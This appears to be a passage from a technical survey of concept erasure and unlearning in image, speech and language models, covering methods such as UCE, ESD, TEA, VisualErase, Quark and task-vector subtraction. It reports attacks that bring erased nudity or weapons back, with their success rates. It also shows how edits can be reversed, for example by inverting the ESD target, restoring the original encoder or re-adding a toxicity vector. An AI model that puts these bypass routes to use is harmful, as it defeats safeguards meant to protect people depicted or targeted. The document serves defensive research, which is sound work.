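Nudity is the most familiar case. A classifier might score a Renaissance nude at 0.6, a photograph for a surgical textbook at 0.4 and a pornographic photograph at 0.1. The surgical photograph is unwanted if the threshold τ is 0.5 and acceptable if it is 0.3. Kong and Chaudhuri's theorem holds for either value, so somebody has to choose τ on other grounds.

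A swastika looks the same in a history lesson and on a recruitment poster. OpenAI decided in 2025 against a complete ban on such symbols because they may have educational or cultural uses, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*. Global Village Space reports that such pictures are allowed only if they do not "clearly praise or endorse extremist agendas". A chatbot can at least try to apply this rule, since it can read the conversation. An image generator whose weights no longer produce swastikas could not draw one even for a history lesson. Refusal training or a filter therefore seems better than unlearning for hateful symbols in general.

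Slurs raise the same problem in text. Someone may quote the abuse they received in order to report it, and members of a group may use a slur among themselves without hostility. A list of banned words treats both uses as abuse, much as Perspective overrated the toxicity of "I'm a gay man". One solution is to distinguish what the model writes from what it is given. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI's rules of early 2025 let the model transform text supplied by the user, for example by translating it, even if the text contained some kinds of restricted or sensitive material. Only sexual content involving minors had no such exception. A victim who wants a threatening message translated needs a model that can still interpret the slur in it, so unlearning should target the model's own use of slurs while preserving its ability to interpret them.

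Some content is harmful only in combination. Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, give the example of children, drinking and wine. Each is acceptable alone, but together they make a picture of underage drinking. "Boys drink beer" has the same theme in different words, so erasing one phrase is not enough. Their method uses two language models, one to propose related combinations and the other to check them. It then trains the image generator to reduce

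a · exp(−D(combination)) + (1 − a) · exp(D(part 1) + D(part 2) + …)

where D measures how far the edited model's noise predictions for a prompt have moved from the original model's, and a is between 0 and 1. Only the early steps of generation count, because they settle the main content of the picture. With a = 0.5, the total starts at 1. If the response to the combination moves by 2 and the parts stay put, it falls to about 0.57. If the parts also move by 2 altogether, it rises to about 3.8. So the training favours edits that change "children drinking wine" but leave "children" and "wine" alone.

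Nie and colleagues tested ten themes, each with 100 combinations. They trained on one combination per theme and had people judge pictures from the other 99. Their method produced fewer pictures of the unwanted theme than five older methods did for all ten themes.

### Who draws the line

Nie and colleagues chose the ten themes themselves, including underage smoking, drinking and driving, and weapons in schools, but also "muslim & pork" and "muslims & drinking". Some Muslims drink alcohol, and a model with this edit would treat an ordinary picture of a Muslim with a glass of wine as unacceptable because of that person's religion, although somebody could also use such pictures to insult Muslims. Even blocking "pregnant women & smoking" would rule out a public health poster. These themes are reasonable test cases for an algorithm, but a company should not put them into a product without asking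 the people concerned.

Company staff decide what most commercial models should no longer produce. In a March 2025 post, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, Joanne Jang, described a move from blanket refusals towards preventing real-world harm. Willison (2025) quotes her view that "AI lab employees should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. It's a good principle, but staff still have to choose the examples and thresholds, even when those thresholds are permissive. Companies also have their own interests, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals, alongside preventing serious harm to people.

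Publishing the rules helps because it lets outsiders object to them. OpenAI presents its rules as a public framework in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) and says it wants AI that more people can understand and help shape. The same reasoning applies to a forget set. An artist or a nurse learns very little from a statement that a model has "unlearned sexual content", but a list of sample prompts would show them what they have lost.

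### What to produce instead

A diffusion model that can no longer draw what the prompt describes will still draw something. *SELECT* (2025) describes concept erasure as redirecting a target to an anchor, which is the thing that the model should produce instead. Written for noise predictions, the training error is

‖ε_new(z, target) − ε_old(z, anchor)‖² + λ · ‖ε_new(z, other) − ε_old(z, other)‖²

where ε_old is the original model, ε_new the edited one, and "other" stands for prompts whose results should not change. Here λ sets how much weight those prompts get.

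Many methods use an empty prompt or "a photo" as the anchor for every concept they erase. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, compared seven anchors for each of several concepts. A synonym did the least damage to other concepts but also erased the target least, because a "waste collection vehicle" is still a garbage truck. Unrelated anchors did about as much damage as an empty prompt. The best anchor was a closely related concept that is not a synonym, such as a moving van for a garbage truck. A likely reason, given in *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026), is that a distant anchor requires larger changes to the weights.

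A broader term is a suitable replacement for the target only if it rarely produces the target. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) recommends replacing "dog" with "cat" rather than "pet", since a picture of a pet will often show a dog. Replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "tower" is fine. When a language model followed this advice, its replacements worked about as well as those chosen by people.

For harmful content, the most closely related concept may not be the best replacement. Replacing nudity with bikinis, for example, would not have helped the women in the Grok pictures. When someone asks a model to undress a person in a photograph, the model should return the photograph unchanged. Replacements can also mislead. If a model silently puts another symbol on the flags at a Nazi rally, a pupil may think the picture is accurate, and a blank image would be less misleading.

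If developers specify no replacement, the algorithm determines what the model produces instead. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) found that some methods, including running training in reverse, often produced one consistent substitute, while others produced varied results. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring* warns that a method without a defined replacement can make the pictures uglier without changing what they show.

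### A worked specification

A developer who wants to release a general-purpose text-to-image model that does not make pornography could describe the unwanted output as "a photograph or photorealistic image that shows an adult's genitals or a sexual act". Sexualized images of children need a separate specification, which should also cover paintings and clothed poses.

Kil and colleagues provide a useful model for the next step, although their method steers pictures and doesn't edit weights. They split sexual content into smaller groups, such as naked bodies and sexual acts, and give each its own replacement. Across seven categories of harm, this raised the average share of relevant pictures that were not fully unsafe from 67.6% to 73.6%, compared with treating each category as a single concept. The developer's table might begin like this:

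| Group | Forget prompts | Near misses to keep | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naked bodies | "photo of a naked man on a beach"; "sunbather wearing nothing" | "man in swimming trunks on a beach"; "marble statue of a naked man" | The same beach, with the man in trunks |
| Sexual acts | "photo of a couple having sex" | "photo of a couple kissing" | The couple dressed and holding hands |
| Nudity nobody asked for | "japanese body" | "diagram of the muscles of the human body" | A dressed person, standing |

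The retain set contains all the near misses and a much larger number of ordinary prompts, such as "a brown horse on a snowy hillside" and "a surgeon at work". The near misses mostly determine where the boundary lies, because each differs from a forget prompt in only one or two respects.

In the formula, the forget prompts are the targets, the replacements are the anchors and the retain prompts are the others. Suppose that for one pixel value the original model predicts 0.7 for the naked man and 0.5 for the man in trunks. The first term starts at (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04 and reaches zero when the edited model predicts 0.5 for both. The second term starts at zero and grows if the edit also changes the prediction for the statue.

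Each group needs many wordings, because a model may learn to avoid the word "naked" and still respond to "wearing nothing". *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) notes that text-only methods miss such rewordings, and that reference pictures help but can also suppress unrelated things with a similar shape or pose. A developer who uses pictures should therefore add look-alikes, such as wrestlers or a dancer in a skin-coloured leotard, to the near misses. The developer should also keep some wordings out of training, as Nie and colleagues did in their experiment, to test whether the model has learned the idea or only the phrases.

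The hardest entries to classify are those that fit the definition badly. "Hyperrealistic oil painting of a naked man" asks for a painting that could pass for a photograph, so it belongs with the forget prompts. Otherwise, anyone could get pornography by adding the words "oil painting". A photograph of a genital rash for a dermatology textbook also meets the definition, although there is nothing wrong with it. The developer could add an exception, but users could then exploit it by mentioning a textbook. For a general-purpose model, it is probably better to accept this loss and state it in the documentation, so that a medical publisher knows to use a different model.

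## Unlearning in image and speech generators

A generator that follows prompts has one part that reads the prompt and another that makes the picture or sound. In Stable Diffusion, a text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, which a second network uses as it removes noise from the picture. A developer who wants the model to stop making pornography can work on either part. They can redirect the request, so that "topless woman" has the same effect as "woman in a summer dress", or retrain the network that makes the picture to respond differently to the same request. Redirection can take as little as a few seconds, but the model keeps the ability to make the unwanted picture.

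### Redirecting a request

Kong and Chaudhuri's method for models that take prompts changes only the conditioning network, H, which turns a prompt c into the numbers H(c) that steer the generator. For each unwanted prompt, the developer chooses an acceptable prompt ĉ to take its place. The edited network H′ should satisfy

H′(c) = H(ĉ) if c is unwanted, and otherwise H′(c) = H(c)

The rest of the generator stays the same, so it responds to an unwanted prompt exactly as it used to respond to the replacement.

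In a model with a few fixed labels, the developer can do this exactly with simple arithmetic. Suppose an image generator has labels for pornography (1), landscapes (2) and portraits (3). The program writes them as one-hot lists, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and H multiplies a matrix M by the list. Multiplying M by (1, 0, 0) gives its first column, so each column holds the numbers that the generator receives for one label. To redirect label 1 to label 3, the developer replaces the first column with a copy of the third.

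| | Column for label 1 | Column for label 2 | Column for label 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original matrix M | (2, 4, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | (1, 3, 6) |
| Edited matrix M′ | (1, 3, 6) | (5, 0, 1) | (1, 3, 6) |

As a formula, M′ = M · R, where R has the rows (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). R turns label 1 into label 3, because multiplying R by (1, 0, 0) gives (0, 0, 1), and it leaves labels 2 and 3 unchanged.

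A request for pornography now produces a portrait. But the generator's other weights haven't changed, so it would still produce pornography if someone gave it the numbers (2, 4, 0) directly. Anyone with a copy of the original model can find those numbers in the old matrix.

Kong and Chaudhuri tried the formula on a small GAN that draws handwritten digits, redirecting 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 9, 8, 7 and 6. The edited model drew the replacements and drew the other digits as before.

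Sentences are harder because there are endlessly many of them and the networks that read them are not single matrices. Kong and Chaudhuri therefore use distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce the outputs of another. They train H′ to reduce

average over other prompts of ‖H′(c) − H(c)‖ + λ · average over unwanted prompts of ‖H′(c) − H(ĉ)‖

At the start, H′ behaves like a copy of H, so all the error comes from the unwanted prompts. Raising λ redirects these prompts more strongly but lets the responses to other prompts drift further. H′ has extra layers because it must respond very differently to sentences that differ by a single word. Training the bird model this way requires captions but no pictures, which helps keep training short.

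### Birds and voices

The bird model was trained on 8,855 photographs with ten captions each. It generates a 64-by-64-pixel image and then enlarges it twice. Each of these three stages has its own conditioning network, so Kong and Chaudhuri distilled the three networks in order. They redirected "blue" to "red", for example, and "white belly" to "black belly". Each edit took about half an hour.

They tested the result with a program that measures how well a picture fits a caption. After the edit for "blue", 90% of the pictures fitted the replacement caption better than the original one, compared with 3% before. For the other edits, the figure was 72% to 84%. An older method that rewrites the image-making layers reached only 15% to 60%, and its pictures were blurry. It was still fairly easy to make the redirected model produce the unwanted feature. A program that swapped words in the prompt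 succeeded in 36% to 66% of cases, depending on the feature, compared with 81% to 97% against the older method.

The speech model, DiffWave, turns a spectrogram (a chart of the pitches present at each moment) into a recording. It was trained on one woman reading aloud but can also reproduce voices that were not in its training data. Kong and Chaudhuri redacted five such voices, using four to six minutes of speech from each. They trained a voice-conversion program to produce replacements with the same words and timing in the original woman's voice. This took about two hours, and the distillation took another one to two.

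After redaction with the larger conditioning network, a classifier still recognised the redacted voice in 3% to 16% of test clips for the four women. For the one man, it still recognised the voice in 40% of clips from the version with the best overall sound. His voice may have been harder to redirect because it differs more from the voice that replaced it, but one man is too few to tell. A 40% failure rate would be poor protection for a politician or for anyone whose relatives might get a fake call asking for money.

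Kong and Chaudhuri also point out that the method is hard to adapt to networks that closely combine processing the prompt with generating the picture. They wrote that most architectures of the time kept the two separate, with some exceptions such as networks that mix text and pictures from the start.

### Editing cross-attention

In Stable Diffusion, the prompt influences the image through cross-attention. At many layers, the network compares each region of the unfinished image with each token of the prompt and adds information from the tokens that fit best. One matrix turns a token's numbers into a "key" for the comparison, and another turns them into a "value", the information added to the image.

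Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues introduced in 2023, redirects concepts by changing cross-attention matrices with a formula. The idea is the same as in the example with three labels, except that a developer has far more phrases to redirect and preserve than one matrix can treat independently. The natural solution is a compromise by least squares. For an old matrix W, the developer looks for the new matrix W′ that minimises

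sum over unwanted phrases of ‖W′c − Wĉ‖² + sum over phrases to keep of ‖W′k − Wk‖²

where c, ĉ and k are the text encoder's numbers for an unwanted phrase, its replacement and a phrase to keep. This expression is quadratic in the entries of W′, so ordinary algebra gives the minimum without a training run. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, put the time for UCE at about two seconds.

One-hot labels such as (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are at right angles, so the developer can change the response to one without affecting the other. But the numbers for phrases such as "watercolour" and "oil painting" overlap, so changing the response to one also shifts the response to the other unless the formula explicitly protects it.

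*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) reports this effect on UnlearnCanvas, a test with 60 painting styles and 20 kinds of object. After UCE had erased a style, 98% of prompts for that style no longer produced it, but prompts for other styles produced the right one only 60% of the time. For objects, the figures were 94% and 39%.

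### Erased Stable Diffusion

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota, Materzynska and colleagues introduced in 2023, retrains the network that removes the noise. Its training target follows from a simple wish, which is that a picture should become rarer the more clearly it shows the unwanted concept c. Let p(x) be the distribution of the model's pictures without a prompt and p(c | x) the probability that picture x shows c. The developer wants

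p_new(x) proportional to p(x) / p(c | x)^η

where η sets the strength of the effect. By Bayes' rule, p(c | x) is proportional to p(x | c) / p(x). Substituting this and taking logarithms gives

log p_new(x) = log p(x) − η · [log p(x | c) − log p(x)] + a constant

The noise that a diffusion network predicts points, apart from a scale factor, in the direction in which the log probability of the noisy picture falls fastest. Each log probability in the formula therefore has a matching noise prediction, and the target becomes

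ε(x, t) − η · [ε(x, c, t) − ε(x, t)]

Here x is now the noisy picture and t is the noise level. The first term, ε(x, t), is the original network's prediction with no prompt. The bracket is what the unwanted concept adds to that prediction, as in ordinary guidance, but the minus sign reverses it. With η = 0, the edited network would ignore the word "naked", while a larger η makes the word push the picture away from nudity.

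In the earlier example, the original network predicts 0.4 for one pixel value without a prompt and 0.6 with it. If the prompt asks for nudity and η = 1, the target is 0.4 − (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.2. A frozen copy of the original network supplies this number, and training adjusts the edited copy until it predicts 0.2 for the same prompt. When a user generates a picture with a guidance strength of w = 2, the program uses 3 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.2, where the original model would have used 1.0. Safe Latent Diffusion makes a similar subtraction during generation, but ESD builds it into the weights, so nobody can remove it by deleting a line of code.

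Somebody could still reverse it with algebra. Kong and Chaudhuri note that if the edited network matches the target exactly, its prediction without a prompt is the same as the original one, and therefore

original prediction for c = [(1 + η) · ε_new(x, t) − ε_new(x, c, t)] / η

In the example, this gives (2 × 0.4 − 0.2) / 1 = 0.6, the value the training was supposed to remove. The attacker has to guess η, and the recovered pictures might be poor because a real edit matches the target only approximately. This is still a weakness, because the target contains the unwanted prediction with its sign changed.

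Lee and colleagues found that ESD reduced the share of Stable Diffusion 1.4 pictures containing nudity from 17.8% to 3.8% on the ordinary prompts in I2P. On UnlearnCanvas, ESD removed styles as thoroughly as UCE and did less damage to other outputs. Prompts for other styles still worked 81% of the time after ESD removed a style, but when it removed an object, prompts for other objects worked only 56% of the time.

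### Concept ablation and Selective Amnesia

The ESD target steers the model away from a concept without specifying a replacement. Concept ablation, which Kumari, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, retrains the network to respond to the unwanted concept as it would to a more general anchor. Its results on UnlearnCanvas are nearly the reverse of ESD's. According to Lee and colleagues, only 61% of prompts for an erased style and 47% of those for an erased object stopped producing it, but the model could still produce other styles and objects at least 90% of the time. This resembles what Bui and colleagues found when they used synonyms as anchors. The pattern does not hold for nudity, where concept ablation left fewer unwanted pictures on I2P than ESD did (1.1% against 3.8%).

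Selective Amnesia, which Heng and Soh introduced in the same year, treats forgetting as a problem in continual learning, the study of how to train a network on something new without erasing what it learned before. The developer trains the model on replacement pictures for the unwanted prompt, with a penalty for changing weights that matter to everything else. Kong and Chaudhuri object that both methods retrain a large diffusion network, whereas redirection adjusts only a small part of the model.

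### Erasing guns without erasing cameras

A model edited to avoid "gun" may still respond to "a futuristic plasma rifle". To address this, *Beyond Text Prompts* keeps the ESD target but changes its input. A language model writes a bank of related phrases, and the text encoder turns each into numbers. Each training step mixes these using random weights that add up to 1, such as half "rifle", three tenths "handgun" and one fifth "plasma gun". Training therefore covers the whole region between the phrases. It also uses generated pictures of guns at several scales to help the network distinguish guns from objects that look like them.

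The test on Stable Diffusion used two automated attacks, UDA and P4D, which search for prompts that make the model draw guns again. It also measured how often the model could still draw a camera. The original model drew one 93% of the time. Co-Erasing, a 2025 method, added reference pictures in a simpler way.

| Method | Guns after the UDA attack | Guns after the P4D attack | Cameras that survived |
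|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 20% | 47% | 68% |
| UCE | 36% | 8% | 87% |
| Co-Erasing | 10% | 15% | 40% |
| *Beyond Text Prompts* | 2% | 4% | 92% |

Including cameras makes this test much more useful than a general score for picture quality. Co-Erasing looks better than ESD on guns, but it also lost more than half the pictures of cameras and did nearly as much damage to those of telephones and umbrellas.

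The 2% is probably somewhat lucky. When the researchers tried banks of 10, 20, 40 and 50 phrases, UDA succeeded 26%, 12%, 20% and 22% of the time. A small number of test prompts is a likelier explanation for the gap than one bank size making the method at least six times as resistant as any of the others. At 20%, the method would only match ESD on that attack, though with far less damage to cameras.

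### Making two prompts look alike

Farashah and colleagues also use redirection, but apply it in the text encoder, so that it also works on newer models without ordinary cross-attention. Their method, TEA, trains on pairs of prompts such as "topless woman in garden" and "woman in floral summer dress in garden". A language model generated 50 prompts for nudity and five safe counterparts for each. As in a GAN, a small discriminator learns to tell the encoder's numbers for the two kinds of prompt apart, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. A second error term keeps the numbers for the safe prompts close to their original values.

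A short proof explains why this should work. Let d/2 be the largest gap that any classifier from a certain set can find between the two kinds of prompt. If the best classifier flags 60% of the nudity prompts and 40% of the safe ones, d/2 is 0.2. Then

share of nude pictures from nudity prompts ≤ share of nude pictures from safe prompts + d/2

so the edited model in this example would produce nudity at most 20 percentage points more often for the nudity prompts. The reasoning is sound, but the set must include classifiers that can predict the image-making network's own behaviour. TEA trains against a much simpler network that examines one token at a time. The bound also says nothing about prompts unlike those in the pairs, so the attack tests matter more.

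Farashah and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with three published sets of prompts designed to make protected models generate nudity. On average, the prompts succeeded 92.6% of the time on the original model, 43.4% after UCE, 32.6% after ESD and 1.1% after TEA. After TEA, the full set of 4,703 I2P prompts produced eight detections of exposed body parts, less than 1% of the original number. TEA took about five seconds to train on one chip, compared with about 42 minutes for ESD.

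One experiment helps to explain why rewordings get past so many edits. Aligning only the words that refer to nudity let one set of attack prompts succeed 28.3% of the time instead of 1.2%. In "a nude woman in a forest", the encoder's numbers for "woman" and "forest" depend on the words before them, so they also carry information about "nude". An edit that corrects only "nude" leaves that information in place.

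Results on newer models are less complete. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 42.8% to 7.5%, compared with 24.9% for the next best method. The researchers then put the edited encoders into FLUX.1-dev, a model from another company, without further training, and the rate fell from 66.2% to 24.5%. Many of the remaining cases were false alarms, where a program that detects body parts had flagged the shoulders or midriff of a clothed person. When a second program rated whole pictures, the remaining rate was below 1% on two sets of prompts and 16.5% on the third.

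Lee and colleagues address the damage that edits to the text encoder can do. Earlier research had traced visual attributes to the encoder's first block of layers, which suggested changing only that block. But when they pushed the block's own output in random directions for nudity prompts, the model lost much of its ability to follow other prompts too. The first block seems to hold basic features that many concepts share, and the later blocks combine them into a meaning. Their method therefore still changes only the first block, but measures the error at the last one:

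error = average over tokens of ‖h − s · r‖²

where h is the last block's output for a token, r is a random direction of length 1 and s sets how far to push. A variant replaces the random direction with the ordinary output for the prompt minus a "nudity vector". The vector comes from comparing pairs such as "naked woman in the apartment" and "woman in the apartment".

With the random directions, the nudity rate on I2P fell from 17.8% to 1.0% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and with the variant it fell to 0.7%. The method had much less effect on FLUX, where the rate fell from 4.5% to 3.2%. FLUX also uses a second encoder for the prompt, which the edit did not change. Combining the method with concept ablation in the image-generating network lowered the rate to 1.1%, better than either edit alone, which is a reasonable argument for editing both the encoder and the network.

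If a model's weights are open, a user can undo an edit to the text encoder by putting the original file back, which takes hardly more effort than deleting a filter. The edit leaves the image-making network unchanged, and OpenAI had already published the encoder used in Stable Diffusion 1.4. These figures don't reflect that weakness, and Farashah and colleagues explicitly leave out attackers who change the weights. Their method is therefore best suited to a hosted service, where five seconds of training and no slowdown for users are advantages.

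### Clothing the picture instead of the prompt

*VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to remove what redirection leaves behind. It starts with 109 pictures of nudity and uses another model to paint suitable clothes onto each, keeping the face, pose and background unchanged. The edited network then learns to treat nudity as a kind of noise.

To see how, let x_nude be the original picture and x_dressed its partner, both in the compressed form that Stable Diffusion works with. The program adds noise ε to the first in the usual way, which gives z = α · x_nude + σ · ε. If a network predicts the noise as e, the clean picture it implies is (z − σ · e) / α. Setting this equal to x_dressed and solving for e gives the target:

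e = (z − α · x_dressed) / σ = ε + (α/σ) · (x_nude − x_dressed)

The target is the true noise plus α/σ times the difference between the two pictures. Suppose that for one value x_nude is 0.9, x_dressed is 0.3 and ε is 0.5, with α = 0.8 and σ = 0.6. Then z is 1.02 and the target is 0.5 + 1.333 × 0.6 = 1.3. Removing that much noise gives (1.02 − 0.78) / 0.8 = 0.3, the value for the dressed picture.

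The network learns this target twice, once with the picture's caption and once with no prompt. Another error term keeps its predictions for the dressed pictures close to the original model's. Training without a prompt mattered most. In a test with Van Gogh's style, TINA+, an attack that uses no words, still recovered the style in 66% of cases from a model trained only with captions. Training only without captions cut this to 2%, and training both ways cut it to 0%.

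For nudity, Xiang and colleagues compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using an automatic judge to check for recognisable explicit nudity. The middle column gives the result for the most successful of six attacks that change the prompt or the numbers derived from it.

| Method | Ordinary nudity prompts | Most successful prompt attack | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.6% | 70.5% | 42.4% |
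| ESD | 2.5% | 46.5% | 39.0% |
| UCE | 0.0% | 14.8% | 41.5% |
| VisualErase | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

After UCE, the model produced no nudity for ordinary prompts, yet TINA+ recovered it about as often as from the original model. UCE had cut the link between the words and the images and left the model able to generate the images. This is good evidence about what the weights still contain, but it matters less for everyday misuse, because TINA+ works backward from an existing image, so the attacker already has something of the kind they want.

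The VisualErase figures are impressive, but the same group developed TINA+, so independent tests would be welcome. The edited model sometimes produces a blur where the body would be, rather than a clothed figure. Picture quality fell only slightly on everyday captions, but this reveals little about how well the model still draws swimwear or marble statues. All the results come from a model released in 2022.

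VisualErase also needs pictures of whatever it is to erase. A developer can collect pictures of adult nudity but cannot assemble 109 sexualized images of children. UCE, ESD and TEA can work from words alone, which makes them easier to apply to the material that most needs removing. VisualErase could help with sexualized images of children only indirectly, by removing adult nudity.

### One set of attacks, three verdicts

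Each of the 2026 papers reports that its method beats older ones, but their tables are not comparable. All three groups that worked on nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4 used MMA-Diffusion, an attack whose prompts are often garbled, and they reported very different success rates for it against the same models.

| | Original model | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farashah and colleagues | 93.2% | 45.6% | 75.5% |
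| Lee and colleagues | 67.9% | 57.4% | 11.6% |
| Xiang and colleagues | 34.8% | 0.7% | 6.9% |

Part of the disagreement comes from how the groups judged the images. The first two used NudeNet, a program that detects body parts. Xiang and colleagues found that it often flags censored or harmless pictures, so they used a stricter definition. But this does not explain why Farashah and colleagues found UCE much worse than ESD while Lee and colleagues found it much better, since both groups used NudeNet with the same threshold. They may have trained ESD and UCE with different settings or on different lists of words.

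A developer should therefore not pick a method by comparing percentages from different papers. Comparisons within one table are more reliable, though researchers have more reason to tune their own method than a competing one. It is safest to test two or three methods on the actual model with the developer's own forget prompts and near misses, which is practical when an edit takes between two seconds and an hour.

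### Photographs that users supply

In the Grok case, users supplied a photograph and asked for a change to it. Research on unlearning has paid less attention to models that work on supplied pictures. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning for Image-to-Image Generative Models*, studied one type, which fills in the missing part of a photograph. An encoder E turns the incomplete photograph into a list of numbers, and a decoder turns the list into a complete picture. The method retrains only the encoder, to reduce

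‖E_new(photograph to keep) − E_old(photograph to keep)‖ + α · ‖E_new(photograph to forget) − E_old(noise)‖

with α = 0.25. The unchanged decoder then completes a forgotten photograph as if it had received random noise. This is redirection again, except that it acts on a picture where Kong and Chaudhuri's method acts on a prompt.

Gaussian noise is a sensible replacement for the forgotten photographs in practice, because it looks nothing like a photograph. Li and colleagues go further and argue that it is the most different replacement among those with the same average and spread as the photographs. That cannot be true in general, since if the forgotten pictures were themselves Gaussian noise, the replacement would change nothing.

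Li and colleagues tested the method on randomly chosen categories of objects and places. In one experiment, a diffusion model had to fill in a missing square of 128 by 128 pixels. FID rose from 14.6 to 107.9 for the categories to forget and only from 12.2 to 13.4 for those to keep. Running training in reverse on the forget set worked less well, raising FID to only 45.7 for the categories to forget and to 34.1 for those to keep. Li and colleagues say that they did not try to remove pornography.

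This approach would not have solved the problem with Grok, because it defines the forget set by what the photograph shows, and the photographs that people gave Grok were ordinary. Making Grok turn photographs of clothed women into noise would have prevented every legitimate edit of those photographs as well as the undressing.

Redirecting the words could also go wrong, since an encoder trained on TEA's pairs might put a woman in a summer dress when the model should return her photograph unchanged. Borrowing the form of concept ablation, a developer could instead train the model to reduce

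‖ε_new(x, photograph, "undress her") − ε_old(x, photograph, "change nothing")‖²

along with a second term that preserves edits such as brightening the sky. This needs no nude pictures, so a developer could also train it on requests about children, using ordinary photographs. It would need many wordings, including requests for bikinis and leotards, and somebody would have to test whether it works.

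Even then, a user could paint over the clothes in a photograph and ask the model to fill in the gap. The model uses the rest of the picture to do this, so there may be no prompt to redirect. Stopping this requires either a change to the image-making network that works without a prompt, as in VisualErase, or a filter that checks the finished picture.

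## Unlearning toxic and dangerous text in language models

Before choosing an unlearning method, a developer has to decide whether to remove a model's offensive manner, its readiness to answer harmful requests, or its hazardous knowledge. A model can have any of these faults without the others. One chatbot might insult a customer, while another politely explains how to poison a neighbour. A third may refuse such questions but still hold hazardous knowledge, such as which changes help a virus to spread, and someone who gets past the refusal can use it.

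The choice of what to unlearn also determines how a developer tests the model. To test the tone of its writing, the developer lets it continue ordinary text and scores the result. Testing its readiness to answer harmful requests takes a set of such requests, and testing its knowledge takes something like an exam.

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, argue that models store factual knowledge and toxicity differently. Recalling a fact depends on a few positions in the sentence, such as the words that name its subject, while toxicity is more spread out. When they trained a simple classifier at each layer of Llama 3.1 to recognise toxic text, the direction that marked toxicity changed a great deal from layer to layer. A method designed for hazardous knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2–3%, compared with 6–24% for a method they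 designed for toxicity.

### Training a model on its own ranked outputs

One way to change a model's manner is to let it write, score the results and train it on the difference between its better and worse texts. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, did this with GPT-2 Large and 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Their procedure repeats three steps:

1. The model continues each prompt, and Perspective scores the result.
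2. The program sorts all the texts collected so far by score and divides them into five equal groups. Each group gets a label, which is an extra token placed before the prompt.
3. The model trains to reproduce each text from its prompt and label.

Each new round of writing uses the best label, so the collection gradually improves. The training maximises

log p(text | prompt, label) − β · (KL divergence from the original model)

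where KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. This penalty discourages the model from earning good scores with broken or repetitive text. After training, the program always supplies the best label.

The table shows results for 10,000 non-toxic prompts with 25 continuations each. Perplexity measures how badly a language model, here a larger version of GPT-2, predicts a text. Low perplexity suggests fluent writing.

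| Method | At least one toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 11.3 |
| Further training on clean text | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method | 4.4% | 14.3 |
| Quark | 3.5% | 12.5 |

The improvement carried over to prompts for short stories, which Quark had not trained on. There the share fell from 61% to 1.8%.

Perspective scores were used both to reward Quark in training and to evaluate it, so the human ratings are a useful check. People who compared single texts found Quark's less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of pairs and more toxic in 7%. But when they compared Quark with the model trained on clean text, they rated each less toxic in 12% of pairs, although the two models' toxicity rates, as measured by Perspective, differed tenfold. This may be partly because toxic texts are rare. The model trained on clean text had a 36% chance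 of producing at least one toxic text in 25, or roughly 2% per text, so most pairs would have contained no toxic text.

Quark has a further weakness if the weights are open. Training covers all five labels, so the model also learns to write like the worst fifth of the collection when given the worst label, which anyone who runs the model can supply.

### Subtracting a toxic model

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, began by making a model worse. They trained GPT-2 Large further on online comments with a toxicity score above 0.8. If θ is the list of original weights and θ_toxic the list after this training, the difference is called a task vector:

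τ = θ_toxic − θ

They then moved the original weights in the opposite direction:

θ_new = θ − λτ

If training on toxic text raises one weight from 0.50 to 0.56, τ is 0.06 for that weight. With λ = 0.5, the edited weight is 0.47. The developer chooses λ by testing several values on held-out examples.

Ilharco and colleagues generated 1,000 texts with each version and scored them with Detoxify, another toxicity classifier. The perplexity in this table measures how badly the edited model itself predicts Wikipedia articles.

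| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Trained on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Trained on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | above 10 billion |

The random vector had no effect, so the direction of the change matters, not just its size. Subtraction produced ten fewer toxic texts in 1,000 than training on non-toxic comments, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse, eliminated toxic text by making the model unusable.

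Toxic comments are also examples of informal English about everyday subjects, so subtracting τ can remove some ordinary ability too. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) found this on the larger Llama-2-7B, where plain subtraction could not reduce toxicity effectively without harming reasoning and general knowledge. Its method compares τ with the task vectors of seven models trained on unrelated material, such as physics books and Roman novels, and removes the part they have in common. Subtracting only the remaining, more specifically toxic component reduced toxicity while preserving the other abilities.

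If both the original and the edited weights are public, anyone can subtract the edited weights from the original ones to recover λτ. They could then use it to undo the edit, or add it to the original model, which would make that model more toxic.

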